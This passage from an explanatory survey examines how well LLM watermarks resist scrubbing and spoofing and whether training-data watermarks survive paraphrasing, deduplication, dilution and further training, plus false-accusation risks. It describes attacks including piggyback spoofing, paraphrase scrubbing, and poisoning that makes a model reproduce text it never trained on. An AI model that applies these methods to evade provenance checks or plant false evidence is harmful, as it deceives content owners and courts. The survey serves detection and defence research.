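Shen, Huang and Wan (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, try to combine the advantages of wide and narrow windows. They start from the smallest-hash method but allow only a few hash values. With 16 values, for example, there is an 88% chance that at least two tokens in an eight-token window share a value. If two tokens share the smallest value, either can determine the green list, so it stays the same when someone changes the other. Shen and colleagues call such tokens equivalent texture keys.

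This change raised the detection rate for watermarked news text paraphrased by ChatGPT from 50% to 79% with an eight-token window, and from 32% to 53% with a 32-token window, at a 1% false-positive rate. Wider windows made it harder to forge the watermark from word frequencies, and using fewer hash values did not make forging easier.

However, 16 hash values allow only 16 green lists, which is too little variety and makes the text worse. The researchers' full method, SEEK, therefore divides the vocabulary into 16 parts, one for each value. Each part has two possible green lists, and the software picks one depending on whether the part's value occurs in the window. Together, the parts can form up to 65,536 lists. Shen and colleagues report that SEEK, compared with the smallest-hash method and a four-token window, gains 82% to 92% in resistance to forging and 6% to 25% in resistance to paraphrasing.

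These gains were measured in experiments against particular attacks. SEEK builds all 65,536 lists from only 32 smaller ones, two for each part of the vocabulary. A forger who exploited this structure might need far fewer samples than one who learned each combination of preceding tokens separately, which the argument for a wide window assumes is necessary. SEEK also doesn't stop piggyback spoofing, which becomes easier as the watermark gets better at surviving edits.

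### Detecting harmful changes

In *DualGuard*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) address piggyback spoofing by training a small model to calculate two watermark signals from the meaning of the preceding text. The signals are similar when that text is harmless and very different when it is malicious. The provider's software normally generates text using the first signal and switches to the second if the model starts to write something malicious.

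Suppose someone edits a harmless marked answer to recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. The detector classifies the altered passage as malicious and looks for the second signal, but the surviving words carry the first because the passage was harmless when the model wrote it. If the provider's model had written the dangerous advice itself, the words would carry the second signal. DualGuard can therefore help separate a model's own harmful output from an attacker's changes, which an ordinary green list cannot do. In the researchers' tests with a small model, the green list had an AUC of at least 0.98 after paraphrasing, but only 0.46 to 0.51 for malicious edits, which is no better than guessing.

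The method depends on the trained model recognising malicious text. The model might detect an edit that turns a plan to develop a railway station into a plan to destroy it, but a changed date of birth or a slightly wrong dose may look harmless. The method's basic rule counts a text as marked if its average score is above zero, which doesn't by itself ensure a low false-positive rate. The provider would have to set a stricter threshold using unmarked text and run the extra model during both generation and detection.

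### Signing the exact text

A digital signature offers a much stronger guarantee against forgery. The provider uses a private key to calculate the signature from a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature for a new or altered text, however many signed examples they collect. This protects the provider against all three kinds of forgery, as long as the private key stays secret.

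However, as Pang and colleagues point out, a single edit can invalidate the signature, so a student could defeat it by changing one word. Hiding the signature in the wording also requires a long text. A common type of signature has 512 bits, and a choice like the one in the weather example can carry at most 0.86 bits on average. Even a perfect encoding would need about 600 such choices, more than many chatbot answers contain.

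Pang and colleagues therefore suggest combining a robust watermark with a fragile signature. Bileve, a scheme from 2024, embeds a coarse signature and a fine one. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) criticises Bileve because embedding the signature distorts the text, and because the signature certifies the sequence of token numbers rather than the text the reader receives. The same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way, so an unaltered copy could fail the check.

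The 2026 paper instead proposes Cocktail, which mixes a robust signal and a fragile one into every token. If both signals are intact, the text is probably unchanged. If only the robust signal remains, the provider's model was probably involved but someone has since altered the text. The provider could then refuse to vouch for the altered wording, but it couldn't tell from the broken signal alone whether someone had corrected a spelling mistake or reversed the medical advice.

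## Does a training-data watermark survive paraphrasing, filtering and further training?

Before training a model on a newspaper's articles, the developer extracts the text from web pages, filters it, removes duplicates and mixes the rest with text from many other sites. The developer may also have another model rewrite it. After the main training, the developer usually trains the model further on other data. Any of these steps can weaken a watermark, even if the developer doesn't know it is there. Cleaning may remove random strings and lookalike characters. Green-list paraphrases should survive cleaning, but they lose much of their signal when another model rewrites the text or when marked text is only a tiny part of the training data.

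### Cleaning

A random string is easy to remove because it looks nothing like the text around it. If the owner draws each character from 100 possibilities, the string has about 6.6 bits of entropy per character, while ordinary English has roughly one. A filter that deletes very improbable lines will catch it, even if the developer doesn't know who put it there. A string hidden in a page's code may be lost before filtering, because extraction software often keeps only the main text of an article. But cleaning isn't always this thorough, and hashes remained in BLOOM's training data.

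Lookalike characters take slightly more work to remove. Standard Unicode normalisation merges different encodings of the same character, but it doesn't change a Cyrillic "а" because that is a different letter from the Latin "a". Hardly any genuine words mix the two alphabets, so a developer can find most of the replacements by searching for mixed words, then reverse them with a table of similar letters. This restores the owner's original text, so the model has no mark to learn.

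A green-list paraphrase contains no foreign text for a filter to delete, because every word is ordinary and nobody can tell the green words from the red ones without the key. If the owner has published only the paraphrase, the developer also has no original to restore. Cleaning can still damage the watermark slightly. For example, changing a punctuation mark also changes the green lists for the next few tokens.

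Differences between models can be a bigger problem. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the radioactivity test requires the paraphraser and the suspect model to share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Their method, STAMP, avoids this restriction because it compares how well the suspect model predicts whole texts.

### Removing duplicates

Exact repetition helps a model memorise a mark, but it also makes the mark easy to find. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) describes two common ways to remove duplicates. One compares whole documents and deletes copies or near-copies. This would leave a newspaper's hidden string in place, since the articles around it differ. The other searches the whole collection for identical passages, often of 50 tokens or more, and deletes the repeats. This could leave only one copy of a 100-token copyright trap that an owner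 had inserted 1,000 times. A much shorter string would escape deletion but would be a weaker mark.

A green-list mark relies on a different kind of repetition, in which short sequences such as "cold and grey" recur across many articles. A developer can't delete sequences this short without destroying the text. But removing duplicate documents still weakens the mark, because it deletes other websites' copies of the articles, so the model reads each article fewer times.

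Shilov and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of repetition without exact copies. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books and inserted ten versions of a 100-token trap into each. One was the reference version, and the others had some of its tokens replaced, usually with plausible alternatives. The table shows how well the model's loss separated the reference versions from traps the researchers had never inserted.

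| What each book contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

When the replacements fall at random, two versions of a trap may still share a passage of 50 tokens, the usual threshold for removal, and it took eight replacements to avoid removal. Shilov and colleagues therefore divided the trap into equal parts and replaced one token in each. With four parts of 25 tokens, the longest unchanged stretch is 48 tokens. The model memorised these traps about as well as those with four random replacements.

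In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, the same researchers later tested four other models to measure how much near-duplicates contribute to memorisation. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced contributed 60% to 65% as much as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced contributed 13% to 19% as much. They also found that near-duplicates are very common in SlimPajama, a public training dataset from which duplicate documents had already been removed. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies that differed in about a tenth of their tokens. A developer could also search for approximate matches, but removing them would delete a lot of ordinary text along with the traps.

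The reference traps also had a perplexity of 90 to 100, far above that of ordinary prose, so a quality filter might remove them. They made up more than 1% of the fine-tuning text, a much larger share than a newspaper could expect its traps to have in a model's main training data.

### Rewriting the text before training

A developer can weaken a green-list mark by having another model paraphrase the text. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, measured how much this reduces the trace the mark leaves in a model trained on the text. Their training text came from a chatbot rather than a newspaper, but it carried the same kind of mark. A 9-billion-parameter model wrote 200,000 marked pairs of questions and answers, the paraphraser DIPPER rewrote them, and the researchers trained Llama-7B on the result three times. They then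 gave the trained model ordinary web text to continue and ran the detector on what it wrote. The table shows the median p-values.

| Watermark and window width | Tokens scored | Trained on marked text | Trained on rewritten text | Trained on unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, h = 0 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.60 |
| Green list, h = 1 | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.36 |
| Green list, h = 2 | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.48 |
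| SynthID-Text, h = 0 | 3,000 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| SynthID-Text, h = 1 | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| SynthID-Text, h = 2 | 1 million | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With a one-token window, rewriting lowered the green list's z-score from about 18.8 to 5.2, so a little over a quarter of the excess green words remained. By the dilution formula, the tester would need about 13 times as much text to restore the original z-score. The tester can usually get that text from a suspect model by paying for more queries, which isn't possible with a student's essay.

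The result is worse for data owners with a two-token window, which the main studies of green-list paraphrases for datasets used. After rewriting, even a million tokens showed no trace of the watermark. Plain rewriting was also the least thorough of the attacks that Pan and colleagues tried.

A newspaper could use a more sensitive test than this one, since it has the text it published and may be able to run the suspect model on it, but how much this would help is unclear. The main robustness experiments for STAMP, TRACE and SPECTRA, the three other paraphrase-based methods, cover dilution or further training but not a developer rewriting the documents.

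Research on near-duplicates allows a rough estimate of how well STAMP, which compares the published version of a text with private ones, would survive paraphrasing. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* reports that models memorise a paraphrase mainly through the tokens it shares with the original, and much less through the shared meaning. If a developer's rewrite changed half of the tokens in an article, the model might memorise the published wording about a sixth as strongly as usual. Some of that wording would also appear in the private versions, so it wouldn't help STAMP distinguish them from the published one.

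Rewriting also makes the answers less useful to the developer as training data. Pan and colleagues tested their models on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions scored out of 10. Llama-7B scored 2.64 before training, 3.86 to 4.24 after training on the watermarked answers, and only 2.90 to 3.40 after training on the rewritten ones. Depending on the watermark, rewriting therefore removed between 44% and 84% of the gain. The losses were much smaller on two multiple-choice tests, where in a few cases the score rose slightly. A newer paraphraser than DIPPER would probably preserve more of the text's usefulness for training.

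### Dilution

Training on a lot of other text can weaken a watermark, even if the developer leaves the marked documents unchanged. Rastogi and colleagues added increasing amounts of web text to the benchmarks they had marked for STAMP. The evidence that a model had trained on the benchmarks weakened at first, but changed very little between 4 billion and 6 billion tokens. They expect larger models to be easier to test because they memorise more.

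Shetty and colleagues tested the effect of dilution by training a 410-million-parameter model on documents from three sources, mixed with either 500 million or 5 billion tokens of other text. Their best membership score for single documents had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.85 with 500 million tokens, but only 0.51 to 0.55 with 5 billion, barely better than guessing. When they combined hundreds of documents in SPECTRA, the p-values were still between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶⁰ across four sources. By their token counts, each source made up 0.001% to 0.003% of the training text, slightly more than the "less than 0.001%" they report.

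STAMP did much worse in the same comparison. Its p-values were 0.0007, 0.01, 0.15 and 0.17, mostly far weaker evidence than its developers obtained with slightly more training text. Shetty and colleagues used a model less than half the size and fewer documents per source, which probably explains part of the difference. They were also testing a competing method.

The developer's filters may drop some of a newspaper's articles. In a STAMP-style test, if only a share $a$ of the articles ended up in the training data, the average difference between public and private versions shrinks to about $a$ times its full size. The owner then needs roughly $1/a^2$ times as many articles for the same evidence, or about six times as many if 40% were kept. Rastogi and colleagues found that STAMP could still detect a benchmark when the model had trained on only 40% of its questions. TRACE also worked when only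 part of the text was marked. *Leave No TRACE* reports a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ after 60,000 tokens with half of a medical dataset rewritten.

As providers mark their output and more owners mark their documents, more of the surrounding text will carry watermarks too. Pan and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 answers with a green-list mark and 100,000 with SynthID-Text. The p-value for the green list rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹. The z-score fell by about half, as expected when only half of the text carries the mark, so the SynthID-Text answers seem to have had much the same effect as unmarked text.

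Two marks can interfere more seriously, but only if their green lists are opposites. When Pan and colleagues gave two teachers lists in which every green word for one was red for the other, the marks cancelled out and the p-value was 0.28. Owners who draw their keys independently won't run into this. With randomly chosen keys, detection became gradually harder as the researchers added teachers and kept the total amount of text the same. The trained model's quality stayed about the same, so a copier could dilute each provider's mark by collecting answers from many providers.

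### Further training

Chatbot developers normally fine-tune a model after its main training, so a watermark has to survive at least one more round of training. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data of which 10% was marked, then fine-tuned it again on human-written text. In a test with open access to the model but no knowledge of its training text, the average log₁₀ p rose from −15 to −8. That makes the p-value about ten million times larger, but the trace itself shrank much less. The corresponding z-score fell roughly 30%, from about 7.9 to 5.6, which a tester could offset by using about twice as many predictions.

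TRACE still detected the watermark after a larger second round of training. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on a fully marked set of instructions and answers, then trained it further on 2.94 million unmarked samples. The p-value rose from 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶, equivalent to a drop of about 40% in the z-score.

Both models started with a very strong trace because marked text made up 10% or all of their fine-tuning data. A newspaper's trace would start much weaker. If it began with a p-value of 10⁻⁴ and lost the same 30%, the p-value would rise to about 0.005. That might still justify further investigation, but it would be much weaker evidence in court.

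### Filtering out marked contributors

In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. Hospitals might do this to keep patient records private. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them. A participant can watermark its text to prove later that the shared model learned from it.

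Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, simulated federated learning with 30 participants, two of which used green-list text. With ordinary averaging, the watermark was clearly detectable in models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, with p-values as low as 10⁻²⁴. They then switched the server to robust aggregation, which discards updates that differ too much from the rest and is normally used to protect a model from faulty or malicious participants. The p-values rose to between about 0.2 and 0.6, which is no evidence of a watermark, and the model's loss increased by at most 0.34%. Even when nine of the 30 participants used watermarked text, the p-value under robust aggregation was 0.73.

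One might suspect that the server was only detecting machine-written text, since the other participants had trained on human writing. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with machine-written text for everyone:

| Logit bias δ | Marked participants whose updates the server kept | p-value with ordinary averaging | p-value with robust aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mark) | 60% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
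| 1 | 22% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1% | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.79 |

A stronger bias made the marked participants stand out more, just as repeating a string makes it easier for a duplicate filter to find. But a company that scrapes the web couldn't use this attack directly. The server can compare participants because each sends a separate update. A company normally shuffles a newspaper's articles with other text, so it has no separate update from the newspaper to discard. The researchers also assumed that the server knew what share of the participants used marked text.

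### The cost of removing a mark

Pan and colleagues needed 31.8 hours on eight graphics processors to rewrite their 200,000 pairs, or about 254 processor-hours. If the pairs averaged 140 tokens, like the similar ones in the 2024 radioactivity study, the same rate gives the following estimates:

| Text to rewrite | Tokens | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| One essay | 1,000 | 33 seconds |
| A large newspaper archive | 100 million | 900 hours |
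| A training collection | 1 trillion | 9 million hours |

DIPPER is fairly slow, and a smaller model with faster software could cut all three figures considerably. Even at this rate, a developer could easily rewrite one newspaper's archive. But a green-list mark isn't visible, so the developer can't tell which newspapers have marked their articles. Unlike a student, who knows exactly which text came from the chatbot, the developer would have to rewrite every source that might be marked, or guess which ones are.

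The student can also read the new essay and correct any mistakes, but a developer can't check millions of rewritten articles by hand, so errors in them may end up in the model. Neither the student nor the developer can be sure that the rewriting removed the watermark, because neither has the key. A developer that rewrites its training text for another reason, such as to improve its quality, would weaken any watermarks in it without extra work.

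Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a green-list watermark is hard to detect in a model trained on each article only once, so many developers won't need to rewrite the text. *Logit Laundering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider can also weaken the signal in its model's outputs, because the tester depends on access that the provider controls.

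## Can a training-data watermark accuse an innocent model?

A training-data watermark can lead to two kinds of false accusation. The first is a false positive, where a model tests positive but was never trained on the marked text. In the second, the test is right that the model was trained on marked text, but the developer didn't take that text from the owner. Better statistics can prevent false positives, but they can't show how a text reached a developer.

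### Green predictions from a clean model

The radioactivity test assumes that a model that has not trained on the marked text will predict green words no more often than chance. Errors in a baseline like this become more serious with more text. In 2022, He and colleagues proposed a watermark that swaps words for chosen synonyms, with a test that assumes each synonym has a fixed frequency in ordinary writing. When Sander and colleagues ran the published code on unmarked questions and answers for their 2024 study, the p-value was 0.76 for 10 lines but about 9 × 10⁻¹³ for 1,000.

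A green list has a better baseline because a random key decides which words are green. However, the owner tests the suspect model on text that the paraphraser wrote with that same key, which can make a clean model look guilty. One reason is that a model that repeats a phrase from earlier in the marked text also repeats its green words, so the test skips windows that have already appeared.

The other reason is selection. Suppose the paraphraser can continue "the weather was cold" with either "and grey" or "but bright". Under the owner's key, "grey" is green after "cold and", and "bright" is red after "cold but". If the paraphraser writes both versions and keeps the one with more green words, it will publish "cold and grey". Given "cold and", a clean model may well predict "grey", which the test will count as green. An ordinary green list avoids this because the paraphraser chooses between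 "and" and "but" before it builds the list for the next word.

Fernandez and colleagues confirmed the effect with WaterMax, a scheme that writes several drafts without any bias and keeps the one with the most green words. They ran the radioactivity test on about 100,000 tokens of WaterMax text and got a p-value of 10⁻⁶ for a model that had never trained on it. With that many predictions, a green share of about 50.8% is enough to produce such a low p-value. Ordinary green-list text gave a p-value of 0.93, and green-list text written with beam search gave 0.76. Beam search also compares several continuations, so it could in principle cause the same problem, but it didn't in this single test.

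An owner could also introduce selection by hand. If a newspaper generates six marked paraphrases of an article and publishes the one with the highest watermark score, it is doing the same thing as WaterMax.

### Ranking the real key

The binomial formula can be wrong even without copying or selection. Fernandez and colleagues explain that any fixed key favours certain word sequences. If some of these are common in ordinary language, the green share of unmarked text may be 50.5% instead of 50%. They describe this for the detection of marked text, but the arithmetic is the same for a model's predictions:

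| Predictions scored | z-score at 50.5% green | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 225,000 | 4.7 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 million | 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran into a similar problem in their 2026 study. When they tried to reproduce earlier results, the model, the text and the key seemed to interact in ways that made the formula unreliable, even after they had removed repeats. They therefore replaced the formula with a ranking:

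1. The owner runs the suspect model on the published text and records its predictions.
2. The owner counts how many predictions are green under the real key.
3. The owner draws $M-1$ other keys at random, in the same way as the real one, and counts the green predictions under each.
4. The owner ranks all $M$ keys from the highest count to the lowest. If the real key has rank $r$, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{r}{M}.$$

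If the model is clean, the real key is equally likely to take any rank, as with the newspaper's random strings. Suppose the green shares of the unused keys average 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. About 16% of them will reach 50.5%, so a real key with that share gets a p-value of 0.16. With 225,000 predictions, the formula would have given a p-value of one in a million.

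Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a million keys. The extra keys require no extra queries, because the model's predictions stay the same and only the green lists change. With a million keys, the smallest p-value they could measure directly is one in a million. For stronger traces, they fitted a normal curve to the scores of the unused keys, so a figure such as 10⁻⁴⁸ depends on the scores following that curve far beyond the range they could check.

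Ranking does not correct for copying or selection. The paraphraser used only the real key, so a copied "grey" is green under that key but under only about half of the others. The owner still has to leave out repeated windows. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang and colleagues avoid this imbalance by having the provider's model write new answers under every decoy key.

### A valid test with an unlucky key

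When Kirchenbauer and colleagues pooled the results for clean models across many keys, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be in a valid test. But one of the two keys in their 10-billion-token experiments repeatedly scored high on clean models when they continued training from the finished Qwen3 model, though hardly at all when they trained from scratch. In one continued-training setting, with a single pass through the marked text, the test did no better than guessing, and the typical p-value for the two keys was 0.13. If the lower-scoring key had a p-value of 0.5, the other's would have been about 0.03, low enough to pass a 5% threshold.

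Both findings can be true because the false-positive rate is an average over the keys the owner might have drawn. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that, half the time, predicts one text very well by accident. The ranking is valid on average, but an owner who draws that text will make a false accusation about half the time.

An owner draws a key once and may then use it to test many companies' models. Suppose that one key in 100 makes every clean model test positive at a 1% threshold, and the other 99 never do. The false-positive rate is still 1%, but an owner who tests 20 innocent companies has a 1% chance of accusing all 20 and otherwise accuses none. If the errors were independent, there would be an 18% chance of at least one false accusation, but almost no chance of more than two or three. A court might see 20 positive results as confirming each other, even though they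 all came from the same unlucky key.

Related models probably share unlucky keys, because they make many of the same predictions on the same text. This would explain why the problem appeared in models that all started from Qwen3.

Earlier studies could easily have missed it. In the 2024 study, all the open-access checks on a clean model used the same secret key. The 2025 benchmark study had only three results for clean models. In it, Sander and colleagues describe the range from 0.1 to 1 as a 99% interval for a clean model, but a valid p-value will fall below 0.1 one time in ten. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may also have filtered out badly behaved keys. Fernandez and colleagues, for example, report trying 50 keys in each setting on 100 unmarked passages of 800 characters and keeping the key whose p-values were closest to evenly spread.

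Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend that owners likewise look for "quiet" keys before marking anything, but this check needs a lot of text. An 800-character passage has about 200 tokens, so a key with a green share of 50.5% would lower the average p-value only from 0.50 to about 0.46. In Fernandez and colleagues' results, the averages for different keys varied by almost that much. An owner should therefore screen keys with as much text as the real test will use, and on models similar to the likely suspects.

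The owner can also run the finished test, with the same key and text, on models released before the documents were published. These models can't have trained on the documents, so a positive result means something is wrong with the key or the text. Unlike ranking, this check can also reveal selection. The most useful comparison is a model closely related to the suspect model, such as the open model from which a company built its own.

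### Trying many keys

An owner who chooses the key after seeing the results can make it look as if a clean model was trained on the watermarked data. With 1,000 independent keys, on average one will reach p = 0.001 by chance, and the probability that at least one will is 63%. The best of a million keys will typically have a p-value of about one in a million. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' software can score that many keys.

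For a green-list mark, a court can check the published documents. If the paraphraser used the key, the documents will contain far more of its green words than chance would produce. If 70% of the tokens are green, 100,000 tokens have a z-score of about 126. A key that the owner found afterwards would give a far lower score. Similarly, a hidden random string should appear in archived copies of the web pages.

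This check doesn't help if the owner did use many keys. A newspaper that uses a new key for each day's edition will have about 1,000 keys after three years. If it tests a model with every key and reports only the smallest p-value, a value of 0.001 is no evidence. The simplest correction is to multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests. To keep the false-positive rate at 1% across 1,000 tests, the newspaper would need a p-value of 0.00001 from one of them. The correction works even if the tests are related, but the newspaper has to count every test it ran, so testing 20 models with 50 keys each also counts as 1,000 tests.

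With such a strict threshold, the newspaper would miss weak traces. If it expects a company to have taken many editions, it would do better to choose in advance a single test that combines all the keys.

### When the mark arrived by another route

If a blogger reposts a newspaper's watermarked articles and a company collects the blog, the test will correctly show that the company's model trained on the articles, but the company may never have visited the newspaper's site. The newspaper could use different keys for its website and for the copies it sends to licensed partners. This would show which edition the text came from, but not who copied it.

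A secret key removes one source of confusion. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) points out that two developers may innocently have similar data because they bought it from the same vendor. Similar text from elsewhere won't carry a watermark made with the newspaper's key. But if a vendor marks all its customers' data with one key, a positive test can't show which customer's data a model used.

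A model can also pick up a provider's mark without its developer deliberately copying the provider's chatbot. Sander and colleagues give the example of a company that pays workers to write training examples, which the workers generate with ChatGPT instead. People also post chatbot answers online, where crawlers collect them. As more of this text carries watermarks, a faint trace of a provider's key will become weaker evidence of deliberate distillation.

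A newspaper's watermark could spread from one model to another in the same way, although it would become much fainter. Suppose 70% of the published text is green, and a model trained on it predicts green words 53% of the time. If a second model trains on the first one's writing and the excess over 50% shrinks by the same factor, the second model's green share will be about 50.45%. Reaching a z-score of 4 would take about 4,400 predictions for the first model and 200,000 for the second. A small test would miss the watermark in the second model, but some of the tests in earlier sections were large enough to detect it.

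Someone could also plant a newspaper's mark on purpose. The easiest way is to copy its marked articles into a public dataset, which doesn't require the key. A forger could also train a model on the newspaper's archive and use it to put the mark on new text, as An and colleagues did with a chatbot's answers. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on planting another owner's text watermark in training data, so the risk has to be estimated from related research.

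A planted green-list mark would need about as much text as a genuine one. In the experiments, models trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens showed a clear trace when about 4 million of those tokens, or 0.04%, were marked. The same share of a 10-trillion-token collection would be 4 billion tokens, many times the size of a newspaper's archive. Larger models may need a smaller share. A hidden random string is far easier to plant. Anyone can copy it from a page's code, and BLOOM memorised some hashes after about 90 occurrences.

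The owner may have the strongest motive for planting a mark. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) examines an attack on image generators in which a copyright owner knows which web addresses a developer downloads from. The owner plants images there that make the model reproduce the owner's work, then sues. To avoid notice, the planted images must not closely resemble that work. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) demonstrates a similar attack on language models, with planted text that makes a model more likely to reproduce a document it never trained on. It lists among the possible attackers copyright trolls, who enforce copyrights opportunistically for money. Zhang and colleagues accept a long reproduced passage as proof of training even without a random draw, and the attack weakens the case for doing so.

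Neither attack targeted a watermark test, but an owner could fool such a test more simply. For example, a newspaper could release its own marked articles under a false name with a free licence, wait for a company to train on them in good faith, and then accuse the company of theft.

An accused company can also fabricate evidence. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) looks at datasets whose owners have planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that teaches a model to respond in a particular way. The accused company creates a different pattern that draws an equally strong response from its model, and presents it as evidence against the owner's claim. A dated record of the original pattern would make this defence less convincing.

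### Fixing the evidence in advance

An owner can create such a record by publishing a hash of the key before releasing the documents. Nobody can feasibly work out the key from the hash, but once the owner reveals the key, anyone can check that it matches. This prevents the owner from choosing a key after the suspect model exists. The record should also cover the documents, the test and the threshold. It should list every key the owner registers, because otherwise the owner could register 1,000 and later reveal only the one that gives the strongest result against the model.

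However, evidence registered early can still be unfair. *FIT-Print* (2025) examines fingerprints, which are test inputs and responses that a developer uses to recognise copies of a model. A dishonest developer can design a fingerprint that also matches other people's models, register it first, and then claim ownership of any model registered later. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that a dishonest accuser can cheat common tests of model ownership by choosing inputs that make independent models respond like stolen copies.

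The owner of a watermark could cheat in a similar way by choosing which texts to publish. Suppose a newspaper draws its key honestly and registers it, then makes six marked versions of each of 1,000 articles. It publishes whichever version gets the most green predictions from an open model. If the scores vary independently, the best of six will be about 1.27 standard deviations above average. Across 1,000 articles, that gives the open model a z-score of about 40. A suspect model that shares 60% of its predictions would have a z-score of about 24, even if it was never trained on any of the articles. Neither registering the key nor ranking it among other keys would prevent this.

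The newspaper could register all six versions of each article and roll a die to decide which to publish. It would later count the articles for which the suspect model predicts the published version better than the other five. A model that wasn't trained on the articles should do this for about 167 of the 1,000. If the count is 220, the p-value is below 1 in 100,000. Quirks of the key or the wording may make one version easier to predict, but they can't bias the test because each version is equally likely to be published. To prove that the rolls were fair, the newspaper could calculate them from a public random number, such as a lottery result, drawn after it registered the versions.

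This is a variation on STAMP, in which Rastogi and colleagues compare published rewrites with private ones. If one key marks all the published versions, a model that happens to favour that key's green words may predict all of them slightly better, and the test will count each article as separate evidence. Choosing the published version's key at random for each article avoids this problem.

Testing the private versions through the suspect company's own service gives the company a copy of them. If it trains a later model on them, the newspaper can no longer use them for comparison. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* describes a similar conflict, in which an owner has to reveal more private data to avoid false positives.

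An independent tester could hold the key and the private versions, run the agreed test and report every result, so that the owner could not pick only the best one. The company could also give the tester, rather than the owner, access to its model. But the tester could still show only that the model was trained on marked text. Someone would have to examine the company's records of how it collected its training data to find out whether that text came from the newspaper, a blog or a free dataset.
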